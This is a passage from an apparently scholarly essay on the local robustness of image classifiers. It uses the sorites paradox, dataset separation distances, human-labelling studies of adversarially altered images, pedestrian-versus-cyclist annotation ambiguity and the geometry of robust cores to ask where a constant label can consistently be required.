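Izza and Marques-Silva also reply to people who limit their claims to a finite set of inputs. They argue that if engineers knew all the inputs in advance, nobody would need machine learning. That is true, since a table of answers would be enough. But a test set can serve as a sample. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, its proposer ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. One of the networks labelled 83.54 per cent of the images correctly. The verifier proved that the label was correct throughout the ball of radius 2/255 for 66.04 per cent of the images, and ran out of time on another 6.58 per cent. If the network's future inputs came from the same source as the test images, the verifier could very probably certify between 65 and 67 per cent of them.

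This is an estimate of a frequency, and Izza and Marques-Silva are right that it guarantees nothing about a particular future input. They add that engineers infer the distribution of inputs from a negligible fraction of the possible ones, and that a distribution makes strange inputs unlikely but not impossible. So the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the test images match the inputs the network receives in use.

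Choosing finitely many inputs doesn't by itself avoid the contradiction. In the previous section's chain of 32 steps, robustness at 16 images forced the two ends to share a label. More generally, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) states that if the balls around the data points overlap to form one connected region, no classifier can keep the correct label throughout every ball unless all the data have the same label. The defence therefore depends on how far apart differently labelled inputs are.

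### How far apart labelled images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in the largest-change norm for four image collections: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, SVHN's photographed digits, and a nine-class subset of ImageNet photographs. They call a set of labelled data r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. For each training image and each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

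| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

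The paper summarises this as a separation of 3 to 7 times the usual radius, although the ImageNet selection is far above that range. Two balls of radius ε don't overlap if their centres are more than 2ε apart, and every collection meets this condition. SVHN is closest to the limit, with a separation of 0.094 where more than 0.062 is needed.

Yang and colleagues left out a few images to get these figures. SVHN's training set contains one picture twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five. It also contains two very similar images with different labels, one of which is clearly wrong. The ImageNet selection has three pictures that occur twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. Two copies of a picture are at distance zero, so no classifier can be right about both when their labels differ, even without perturbations. Leaving out three of SVHN's 73,257 training images is reasonable.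 But an image with two labels may also be one that people disagree about, and removing every such image would make any collection separated, whatever its subject.

For separated data, Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust on all of it. The classifier measures how far an input is from the nearest example of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose x is an example of class A, and somebody moves it by less than r. The result is still less than r from class A. Every example of another class was at least 2r from x, so it is still more than r away, and the label remains A. (Their theorem also allows a move of exactly r, but an input midway between two classes could then be a tie.)

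In the one-feature example, training points with different labels are at least 0.3 apart, so r is 0.15. The nearest-class rule puts the boundary at 0.55, midway between 0.4 and 0.7. This classifier is locally robust at all five points for any radius below 0.15, while the trained classifier was robust at all five only for radii below 0.0054. The nearest-class classifier still fails at 0.55, because the rule puts the boundary as far as possible from the data but doesn't remove it.

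Building such a classifier requires knowing where the data are, including data it hasn't yet seen. When Yang and colleagues let a network train on the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images, its predictions on 99.99 per cent of the test images withstood attacks of radius 0.031. When they kept the test images out of training, as is normal, the best figure in their experiments was 52.32 per cent. The theorem shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these images, but it doesn't provide a way to train a network to be both.

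### From curated pictures to a road

Yang and colleagues attribute the separation partly to the quality of the datasets. They write that some dogs may look like cats, but "standard image datasets are quite clean" and mostly lack such images. They warn that relying on curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and give the manoeuvring of self-driving cars as a task that needs a broader kind of robustness. They also distinguish the images in a dataset from the source that produced them. With unlimited sampling, the source might produce differently labelled images that are arbitrarily close together, but too rarely for them to appear in a test set.

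Adding images to a collection cannot increase its smallest distance. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to decide how much random noise to add when testing a classifier. Half the distance is 27 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10, but only 0.004 for a set of 4,674 points in two dimensions, with each coordinate scaled to run from 0 to 1. This difference comes mostly from the norm. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and a large difference between two pictures at any one of them makes the distance large. Resemblance matters too, since Yang and colleagues found smaller separations when they shuffled the labels. Even so, two photographs can be far apart under this norm and still show nearly the same scene.

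A camera on a road records scenes that a curated collection would leave out. Designers make traffic signs easy to tell apart, so a random sample of signs should contain few borderline cases. Nobody designs the way people get on and off bicycles to be easy to classify. Over a year, a camera at a junction could record thousands of people doing so, and annotators who may only choose "pedestrian" or "cyclist" have to switch labels somewhere in each sequence. Certificates for clear photographs remain true, but the share of clear photographs in the test set no longer estimates the share on the road. An engineer could discard the unclear frames before testing, as the compilers of benchmarks in effect do, but the test results would then not cover frames that the car still has to respond to.

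### Blends, film and fog

Whether borderline road scenes bring back the sorites paradox depends on the size of the steps between them. The blends in the chain proof have small enough steps, but no road camera would record them, so the proof does not apply if an engineer requires robustness only at real photographs.

A film of the woman mounting her bicycle has the opposite problem. Every frame is natural, but neighbouring frames can be far apart. If her image moves across the picture at 100 pixels a second and the camera takes 30 frames a second, she moves more than three pixels between frames, and some pixels can change by far more than 8 levels out of 255. When they do, each frame lies outside the other's ball and the two balls needn't overlap, so a classifier can be locally robust at both frames and still call one a pedestrian and the other a cyclist. A collection can therefore be well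 separated and still be full of borderline scenes.

The gap between frames depends on how fast the camera shoots. Each pixel of an idealised camera records the average brightness of a small square of the view. If the whole view shifts by a fiftieth of a pixel, new scenery fills at most about 2.8 per cent of each square, so its brightness changes by at most 0.028, or about 7 levels. At 100 pixels a second, a camera taking 5,000 frames a second would produce such steps, ignoring sensor noise and flickering light. Classifiers aren't trained on such film, but an ordinary camera could take any of its frames by firing at that moment. A classifier that always gives a label therefore can't be locally robust at every possible photograph of her journey either, if it labels the beginning and the end differently. For ordinary film, the defence depends on the low probability of meeting a frame within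 ε of the boundary.

Rotating a picture gives a natural chain without any film. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn. Rotating a 28 by 28 pixel picture by a twentieth of a degree moves its corners by less than a fiftieth of a pixel. It takes 3,600 of these rotations to get from the 6 to the 9, and none of them changes any pixel by more than 8 levels. Somewhere along the way, the digit lies on its side and is neither clearly a 6 nor clearly a 9. This is a sorites series, and each step is within the radius usually used for colour photographs.

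VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of natural changes of this sort called MetaRoom, which contains views of indoor objects from a slightly moving camera. A tool must prove that the label stays the same while the camera moves by, for example, up to a hundredth of a millimetre either way. Covering one metre of camera movement would take 50,000 such proofs, each for an interval that starts where the last one ended. If the classifier labelled the view as one object at the start of the metre and as another at the end, at least one of these proofs would be impossible.

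Fading is the shortest natural chain. Each step mixes a little more mid-grey into a photograph of the woman on foot, until only grey is left. No pixel is more than 128 levels from mid-grey, so 16 steps of 8 levels are enough. Another 16 steps turn the grey into a photograph of her riding. The total of 32 steps is as many as a direct blend needs in the worst case. The images look like a street in thick fog, though real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A classifier that always gives a label must change it somewhere along the chain.

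The cause here is that the picture contains less and less evidence of what the woman is, and at mid-grey it contains none. The vagueness of "pedestrian" is not the cause, since a woman riding in fog is clearly a cyclist. A designer could try to confine the change of label to pictures too faint for anyone to make out, where little would be lost. By contrast, a better camera would not settle whether a woman with one foot on the pedal is a pedestrian.

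### A constant label or a correct label

The fog also raises the question of what the classifier ought to output for an altered picture. The requirements so far, including the one that Casadio and colleagues call classification robustness, compare the label of an altered input with a label for the centre of the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish this from comparing it with the altered input's own correct label. Write c(x) for the correct label of x, which comes from a labelling oracle, meaning whatever standard settles which labels are right. In practice this is usually the judgement of a group of people. At an input x, the two requirements on a classifier f are:

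Constant in the ball: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = c(x).

Correct in the ball: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = c(x′).

The paper defines a risk for each as the probability that a randomly drawn input violates the requirement. Its inputs are lists of bits, and it measures distance by the number of bits that differ, but the distinction applies to any distance.

Only the constant requirement has the form of tolerance. A classifier that always agrees with the oracle meets the correctness requirement at every input, and its label changes exactly where the correct label does. Suppose the one-feature classifier's boundary, 0.6946, is also the correct boundary. At x = 0.7 with ε = 0.1, the constant requirement fails because 0.7 has label 1 and 0.65 has label 0. The correctness requirement still holds, since 0 is the correct label for 0.65.

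A classifier can also satisfy the constant requirement and violate the correct one. Suppose the correct boundary is at 0.6 instead. At x = 0.4 with ε = 0.25, the ball runs from 0.15 to 0.65, and the classifier gives label 0 throughout, which is correct at 0.4. But the correct label from 0.6 upwards is 1, so the classifier is wrong from 0.6 to 0.65. It satisfies the constant requirement only because it misses the change in the correct label.

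Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case in which the correct label depends on whether a certain group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group changes the correct label, so a classifier that is right about every input violates the constant requirement at every input, even when the radius is a single bit. Large radii cause similar trouble for any subject. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when the ball is the whole input space, the best classifier by the constant standard gives every input the same label, while the best by the correct standard is the oracle itself.

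These are strong reasons to prefer correctness, but it is much harder to check. Checking the constant requirement takes one correct label per ball, which a labelled test set already contains. Checking the correct requirement takes the correct label of everything in the ball. For a digit image of 784 black-or-white pixels, a ball of radius one pixel contains 785 images, and a ball of radius two contains 307,721. If brightness can take any value, the ball contains infinitely many. A verifier can still prove things about the network throughout such a ball because it has the network's formula, but nobody has a formula for human judgement.

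Labels outside the ball may not help either. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine that one bit determines the correct label and that this bit equals another one throughout the data. A learner cannot tell from any number of examples which bit matters, and a classifier that uses the wrong one still labels every example correctly. If either bit is flipped, the two possible rules disagree. Whatever classifier the training produces, its risk is at least one half under one of the two rules. Similarly, if every cyclist in a collection of photographs wore a helmet and no pedestrian did, the photographs would not show how to label a rider without a helmet.

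The choice of standard matters most when many inputs lie near a boundary. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the correct-in-the-ball standard because its learning problems have considerable probability near the decision boundary. A road camera at a busy junction also receives many inputs near a boundary. However, the decision lists in that work are exact rules, so every input has a correct label. Applying the same standard to the woman with her foot on the pedal requires a function c with an exact boundary, and ordinary use of "pedestrian" doesn't seem to supply one. A court or a committee of annotators can set one, and a classifier can then label every input correctly by that boundary.

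If the correct label is the same throughout the ball around an input, the two requirements coincide. A certificate for a clear photograph then establishes correctness as well as constancy, and the engineer needs only the label at the centre. A verifier can't check whether the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, because that depends on the people who supply the labels.

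## Do people's own labels survive every small perturbation?

People often change their label for a picture when it is altered within a radius that engineers treat as safe. How often depends on the radius, the kind of picture and how cleverly the alteration is chosen. An engineer who requires one label throughout a ball is assuming that people's labels don't change inside it.

If people's answers fix one label for every picture, the chain proof implies that, for any radius, their labels change inside some ball of that radius. That ball might be centered on a blurry blend of no practical interest. Engineers use balls centered on clear test pictures, so researchers have altered clear pictures and asked people what they see.

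### Altered digits

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish the familiar sensitivity-based adversarial examples from invariance-based ones, in which a small alteration changes the correct label but not the classifier's label.

They made invariance-based examples from 100 random MNIST test images. For an image of an 8, for example, their program searched the training images of other digits for a suitable match. It could rotate these images by up to 20 degrees and shift, slant or resize them, since such changes don't normally turn one digit into another. It then moved every pixel of the 8 towards the match, as far as the radius allowed. A second version changed as few pixels as it could, each by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that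 enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the evaluators gave the digit the same new label.

| Who altered the images | Limit | Images on which people switched label |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | 0% |
| program | largest change 0.3 | 21% |
| a researcher, by hand | largest change 0.3 | 26% |
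| program | largest change 0.4 | 37% |
| a researcher, by hand | largest change 0.4 | 88% |
| program | as few pixels as possible (26 on average when successful) | 55% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two, so unclear originals don't explain the changes of label. The figure rose from 37 to 88 per cent because a person with an editor could find alterations that the program missed, so each percentage is a lower bound on how many balls contain a change of label. A change of 0.4 is easy to see, so these results show that researchers had been treating a very perceptible change as harmless, not that imperceptible changes matter.

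The study's most striking case is a classifier that other researchers had certified. They proved that it gives the correct test label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 around 87 per cent of the MNIST test images. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius, the classifier gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the evaluators on 63 per cent according to the paper's results, or 60 per cent according to its introduction. It agreed with them on 12 per cent of the hand-made images, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits.

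Most of this follows from counting. People changed their label on 37 of the 100 images, so a classifier that never changes its label can agree with them on only the other 63. The proof is sound, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but it shows only that the classifier's label stays constant, and the people who changed their labels did not think that label was correct.

Other robust networks fared similarly. On the images where people had changed their label at radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33 per cent of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 never did. The second figure is almost inevitable, for the same reason. More surprisingly, the damage extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at radius 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more, and even training at radii below 0.1 did some harm. *Exploiting Excessive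 Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, had already reported that the more robust models agreed with people less often on such images.

A network can be wrong about so many altered digits and still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the tidiness of the data. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. It would be a poor clue for handwriting in general, but it is very robust in MNIST, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a change of 0.4 can't move them past one half. A network can rely on such clues without losing accuracy on the test set, which contains no digits like the altered ones. The wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled MNIST images are therefore weak evidence about where people's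 labels change.

Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network. These results all come from MNIST's small, centred digits. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

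The paper traces the problem to a mismatch between the norm and people's labels. In one of its examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of Euclidean size 19, while random speckle of the same size is imperceptible. Suppose that no smaller change would turn the bird into something else. A requirement with a radius of 15 doesn't cover the speckle, so a network can meet it and still be too sensitive, mislabeling the speckled goldfinch. A requirement with a radius of 20 covers both the speckle and the pineapple, so a network that meets it must be too invariant, calling the pineapple a goldfinch.

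People tolerate some large alterations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an experiment in which six people sorted photographs into ten classes while geometric patterns covered the pictures at various opacities. The researchers had picked a pattern that fooled some networks especially often. The people scored above 93 per cent at every level of difficulty. The test was small, with only 25 photographs per level, but it fits the goldfinch example, because a large change to the pixels can leave the label unchanged.

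The argument shows that a single radius under a mismatched norm can't rule out both failures. It doesn't show that every classifier must fail in one way or the other, though the trade-off is sometimes read that way. A person who looks at both pictures of the goldfinch labels both correctly, and a classifier that copied this person would avoid both failures. A network that meets the requirement at radius 15 may also handle the speckle correctly, but the requirement doesn't guarantee it.

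### A distance that matches people's labels

It would be hard to replace the norm with a distance that always fits the labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every picture is nearer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, by showing how to convert each into the other.

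1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Pick one example of each digit. Given a new picture whose correct label is 3, the example of a 3 must be nearer to it than the other nine examples are. So the rule "choose the label of the nearest example" is always right, and it needs only ten examples.
2. Suppose we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two pictures as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

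The second distance avoids the sorites paradox. A ball of radius one half around any picture contains exactly the pictures with the same label, so a perfect classifier is robust everywhere and no chain of small steps leads from "pedestrian" to "cyclist". But the engineer had to know every label in advance to define this distance.

Any other aligned distance is just as strange near a boundary. The last frame of the woman's journey that the oracle labels a pedestrian looks almost identical to the next frame, which it labels a cyclist. Yet an aligned distance must put the earlier frame closer to a picture of a child in a playground than to the next frame. No measure of how alike two pictures look could do that.

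The lemma is about perfect agreement for every picture, which is much more than an engineer usually needs. A ball around one clear photograph is usable if it is small enough that the label doesn't change inside it. The lemma doesn't determine how small that is, and a standard norm with a modest radius might still work for most clear photographs.

### Colour photographs at the usual radius

The usual radius for CIFAR-10's small colour pictures is 8/255, less than a tenth of 0.4. Researchers have commonly assumed that changes this small cannot alter what a person sees. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found reason to doubt this while investigating why progress on CIFAR-10 had stalled.

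Their best network correctly labelled 93.68 per cent of the unaltered test images and 73.71 per cent after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, altered them. The previous record under AutoAttack was about 71 per cent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust networks.

The team also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted a formula to their losses (a loss is a measure of error):

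loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. With ideal artificial training images, the fitted value of E was 0.48. A second fit estimates accuracy under attack as roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, so the formula predicts that accuracy levels off at about 89.8 per cent, however large the network and the training set. This extrapolates far beyond any accuracy the team had reached. The team's other formula for ideal data leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87 per cent under the same conversion.

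The researchers examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network to find out what the remaining errors might be. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled each image and stated whether their confidence was high or low. The three people later labelled the unattacked originals too. Their accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the attacked images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 per cent.

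The team then estimated people's accuracy on all 10,000 attacked test images, assuming that they would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right. The average was 90.46 per cent, which implies that the three people correctly labelled, on average, 64 per cent of the images that fooled the network. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44 per cent of those images, which would give it 85.31 per cent overall.

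The match between this estimate and the predicted plateau is suggestive because the formula uses no data about people. The paper's explanation is that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so neither people nor networks can get them right except by luck. But this tenth includes ordinary human error, since the three people also made mistakes on the original images, which are tiny and sometimes hard to read.

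A stricter count gives a smaller number, 727 invalid images, or 7.3 per cent of the 10,000 in the test set. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. They called an invalid image deceptive if the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, as when a cat came to look like a bird. About 280 of the invalid images, or 39 per cent, were deceptive, and the rest showed nothing clearly. When the researchers removed all the invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

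The only human labellers were three colleagues who knew the collection well and knew the purpose of the project. They saw only images that had fooled one network, so testing the assumption about the other 7,371 would require showing those to people too. The figures may also understate the problem, because AutoAttack searches for alterations that fool the network, not people, and the labellers saw only one alteration of each picture. Local robustness concerns every alteration in the ball, so some of the other balls probably also contain a picture that people would label differently.

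The same thing can happen during training. Robust networks learn from altered pictures that keep their original labels. The paper shows a picture of a horse that a training attack had turned into something between a dog and a horse, which the network would still be taught to call a horse.

### Two photographs and a programming error

Later evidence at 8/255 is mostly anecdotal. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes attacks on a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of one network. Two of the successful attacks changed the classifier's label from house to road and from sea to mountain. Fort showed both altered pictures to a lecture audience in Lausanne in November 2024, with a short list of possible labels, and most of the audience agreed with the classifier's new labels. He gives no head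 count, and two pictures chosen by the speaker can't establish how common the effect is. Fort suggests that researchers stop treating every label change within 8/255 as a failure of robustness.

The same note contains a real example of the sorites in computer code. Another team had reported an attack that almost completely defeated Fort's classifier. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8 levels out of 255, but it measured that change from the result of the previous round instead of from the original photograph. In Fort's replication, the total change was about 15.8 levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160. Each step was small enough to count as harmless, but the final pictures were plainly ruined. The other team acknowledged the mistake.

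A change of 8/255 can also be visible to people. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers asked 330 people to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. They used a picture altered by 8/255 as their example of a highly perturbed image. But noticing an alteration is different from changing one's label, since a person can see that a photograph of a ship has been altered and still be sure that it shows a ship.

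### Larger photographs

Small random changes to a picture almost never change what people see in it, which is one reason researchers long believed that no small change could. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested that belief in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 brightness values. They measured changes with the Euclidean norm, under which two pictures can be at most 388 apart and typical photographs are about 130 apart. They estimated that people's labels withstand random changes of size up to 30.

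The researchers then used neural networks to find alterations within that limit. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine animals. Alterations designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. But at size 30, alterations designed to fool a network trained for robustness led people to choose a different animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

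People couldn't answer that they saw none of the nine animals, so some of their answers may reflect confusion. The 60 per cent figure is therefore better evidence than the 90 per cent figure, since confusion alone wouldn't lead so many people to the intended animal. The short viewing time is a smaller worry, because times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

In the same experiment, blending a photograph of a dog towards a photograph of a cat by the same Euclidean distance had no visible effect on people's answers. So a network can find chains that change a person's answer over a much shorter distance than the straight chain between two photographs. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar contrast between random and designed alterations in networks.

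This doesn't show that the radii used in practice are too large. Changing every brightness value by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean size of about 12, well below the size of 30 that produced the large effects. The most effective network in the study had been trained at a radius of 3. People began to choose the target animal more than 10 per cent of the time when the alterations reached a size of about 9, and they needed about twice as much alteration as comparable networks did for the same effect. The researchers don't claim that every photograph has such an alteration nearby, and they collected as few as two people's answers for some images.

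### Agreement outside the ball

A network could label every picture inside its balls correctly and still disagree with people about pictures that lie between the balls. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four networks trained to withstand changes of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they used an image generator to make pictures that one network confidently labelled as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

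The networks agreed with individual answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50, because exactly one network of each pair agrees with any given answer, but no network did clearly better than the others. A network that drew its boundaries where people do would have matched about 86 per cent of the answers, as a simulation in the paper confirmed. People mostly agreed with each other, and a person's answer matched the majority of the other nine at least 85 per cent of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks stayed close to 50 per cent.

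The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These networks' labels matched an individual person's 67.3 per cent of the time on average, whereas two people's labels matched 81.3 per cent of the time. More robust networks did not match people's labels noticeably more often.

The pictures in this study lay outside the small balls around photographs, so the result is evidence about regions that local robustness doesn't constrain, not a failure of local robustness. Reznik and colleagues point out that training for robustness gives no direct guidance about where category boundaries should lie outside the balls.

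### One foot on the ground

In all these experiments, people started from a clear picture, and someone had to work to change their label. On a road, the labels are often uncertain before anyone alters the image. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in the labelling of street scenes used to train driving systems. Labelling guides commonly define a pedestrian as someone walking or standing and a rider as someone riding. Neither definition covers a cyclist sitting on the saddle while waiting at a traffic light, so many guides add a rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian.

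The rule is simple, but a photograph often doesn't show whether it applies. The other foot may be behind the bicycle, or the person may be too far away for anyone to see whether there is a bicycle. The researchers show several such pictures and expect annotators to disagree about them. A guide can add rules, such as always choosing "rider" when one leg is hidden. But no finite list covers every case, and annotators make mistakes with a long list because they can't remember it.

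The rule also gives odd results for the woman with the bicycle. While she scoots with one foot on a pedal, the rule makes her a pedestrian each time her other foot pushes off the ground and a rider each time she glides, so her label may change many times before she reaches the saddle. The court in *Crank v Brooks* would not have counted her as a foot passenger while she was scooting. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels could therefore classify a photograph of her scooting correctly by their standard but wrongly by the court's.

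Schwirten and colleagues also measure how ambiguous a picture is. Several annotators answer a yes-or-no question about it, and they may also reply that they can't tell. If n is the total number of answers, the paper's formula simplifies to:

ambiguity = 1 − |number of "yes" − number of "no"| / n.

The measure is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer, and 1 when the definite answers are evenly split or nobody can tell. With ten annotators, eight "yes" and two "no" give 0.4. Six "yes" and four "can't tell" also give 0.4, although none of the definite answers conflict.

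The researchers applied the measure to EuroCity Persons, a large collection of street photographs. The collection has one label for each person pictured and no record of disagreement, so they used a trained model to estimate the annotators' answers that the formula needs. They describe these estimates as highly accurate, but the evidence they cite was unpublished.

They asked whether the object is a human being, not whether a person is a pedestrian or a rider. The woman with one foot on the pedal would probably score close to 0, because she is obviously human. The measured ambiguity comes mainly from people who are blurred, distant or hidden, and it rises as more of the person is covered. It therefore doesn't show how many people in the photographs are borderline cases of "pedestrian", though the formula would work equally well if somebody collected answers to that question.

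Finally, the researchers trained a pedestrian detector twice, once on all the data and once without the examples whose ambiguity was 0.65 or more. The second detector made fewer false detections and did better on most of the test photographs. But it missed slightly more people, and it did worse overall on people who were 40 to 80 per cent hidden, because removing ambiguous examples had taken many hidden people out of its training data. Removing ambiguous examples from the test set improved the scores of both detectors.

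## Where can an unchanged label consistently be required?

Suppose an engineer requires some inputs to keep the label "pedestrian" throughout their perturbation balls of radius ε, and others to keep the label "cyclist". A classifier that labels every input can meet both requirements if and only if every input in the first set is more than 2ε from every input in the second.

### The robust core

The robust core of a label is the set of inputs whose whole perturbation ball receives that label. For a label A:

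core of A = all x such that f(x′) = A for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A classifier is locally robust at an input exactly when the input belongs to one of its cores. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that the cores of any two labels lie more than 2ε apart. The proof uses the point halfway between an input in one core and an input in the other.

1. Suppose that x₁ is in the core of "pedestrian", x₂ is in the core of "cyclist", and the distance between them is at most 2ε.
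2. Let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2. This midpoint is at most ε from x₁ and at most ε from x₂.
3. Since m is in the ball around x₁, its label is "pedestrian". Since m is in the ball around x₂, its label is "cyclist".
4. But f gives m only one label, so the distance between x₁ and x₂ must be more than 2ε.

The midpoint has to be a possible input. If there were no inputs between 0.4 and 0.7, the one-feature classifier would be locally robust at both with a radius of 0.2, even though they are only 0.3 apart. Ordinary image files avoid this problem under the largest-change norm when ε is a whole number of brightness levels. If a pixel differs by 15 levels between two images, an image in between can differ from one by 7 levels and from the other by 8 in that pixel.

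When x can be any number, the one-feature classifier changes its label from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. At ε = 0.1, the core of label 0 contains every x below 0.5946, and the core of label 1 contains every x from 0.7946 upwards. The training points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 are in the first core and 1.0 is in the second. The training point 0.7 is in neither, even though the classifier labels it correctly. The gap between the cores is 0.2 wide, and it would be just as wide with the boundary at 0.55, where the nearest-class rule put it.

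A gap of more than 2ε is also sufficient. A classifier can label everything within ε of the first set "pedestrian" and everything else "cyclist". This meets both demands because, with a gap that large, no input is within ε of both sets.

The condition limits the radius for any collection of labelled pictures. Yang and colleagues found two MNIST training images with different labels that are 0.737 apart. For a classifier to label both correctly and be locally robust at each with a radius of 0.4, they would have to be more than 0.8 apart. No classifier can therefore label all the training images correctly and be locally robust at each of them with that radius.

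The limit is lower still if people's labels determine what is correct. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand, moving each at most 0.4 from its original, and people gave most of them a new label. A classifier that agrees with people about an original and its relabeled version can't be locally robust at both with a radius of 0.2 or more.

### Leaving the core

A requirement that holds throughout the core doesn't bring back the sorites paradox. For every classifier and all inputs x and x′ within ε of each other, the following is true:

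if x is in the core of A, then f(x′) = A.

The argument about the 1,000 pictures worked because each conclusion, such as "Picture 2 shows a pedestrian", was the starting point for the next step. In the statement above, the if-part is about the core but the then-part is about the label. A neighbour of a core member has the same label but may not be in the core, and if it isn't, the argument stops there. With the one-feature classifier, 0.55 is in the core of label 0. Its neighbour 0.62 also has label 0 but isn't in the core, because it is less than 0.1 from the boundary.

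An engineer might want to close this loophole by requiring every neighbour of a core member to be in the core too. Any input within 2ε of x can be reached from x in two steps of at most ε, by way of the midpoint, so the stronger requirement holds at x exactly when the label is constant throughout the ball of radius 2ε around x. Requiring the same of the new, smaller core gives a radius of 3ε, and n requirements, counting the original, give a radius of nε. The table shows the results for the one-feature classifier when x runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1.

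| Number of demands | Radius | Core of label 0 | Core of label 1 | Training points in a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 0.5946 | from 0.7946 | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | below 0.4946 | from 0.8946 | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | below 0.3946 | from 0.9946 | 0, 0.3, 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | below 0.2946 | empty | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | empty | empty | none |

The same happens to any classifier that uses two labels, provided that small steps connect all its inputs. Any two 8-bit images can be joined by a chain of 32 steps of at most 8/255 each, so 32 demands at that radius empty every core. At a radius of 0.4, three steps join any two images, so three demands are enough.

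An engineer therefore has to stop at some number of demands, usually one. Stopping there is consistent, but some inputs that pass the requirement will have neighbours that fail it. In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's similar account, knowledge of vague matters requires a margin for error, and knowing that one knows requires a wider margin.

### Two zones that are easy to confuse

The inputs outside every core lie within ε of a label change and form a strip around the model's decision boundary. Training determines where the strip lies, and the radius determines its width. A classifier that always answers and uses two labels can't get rid of the strip.

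The concept's borderline region is a different set of inputs, consisting of the borderline cases of "pedestrian", such as the pictures of the woman with one foot on the pedal. No single label is right for these pictures. Retraining the network or choosing another radius doesn't change which pictures are borderline.

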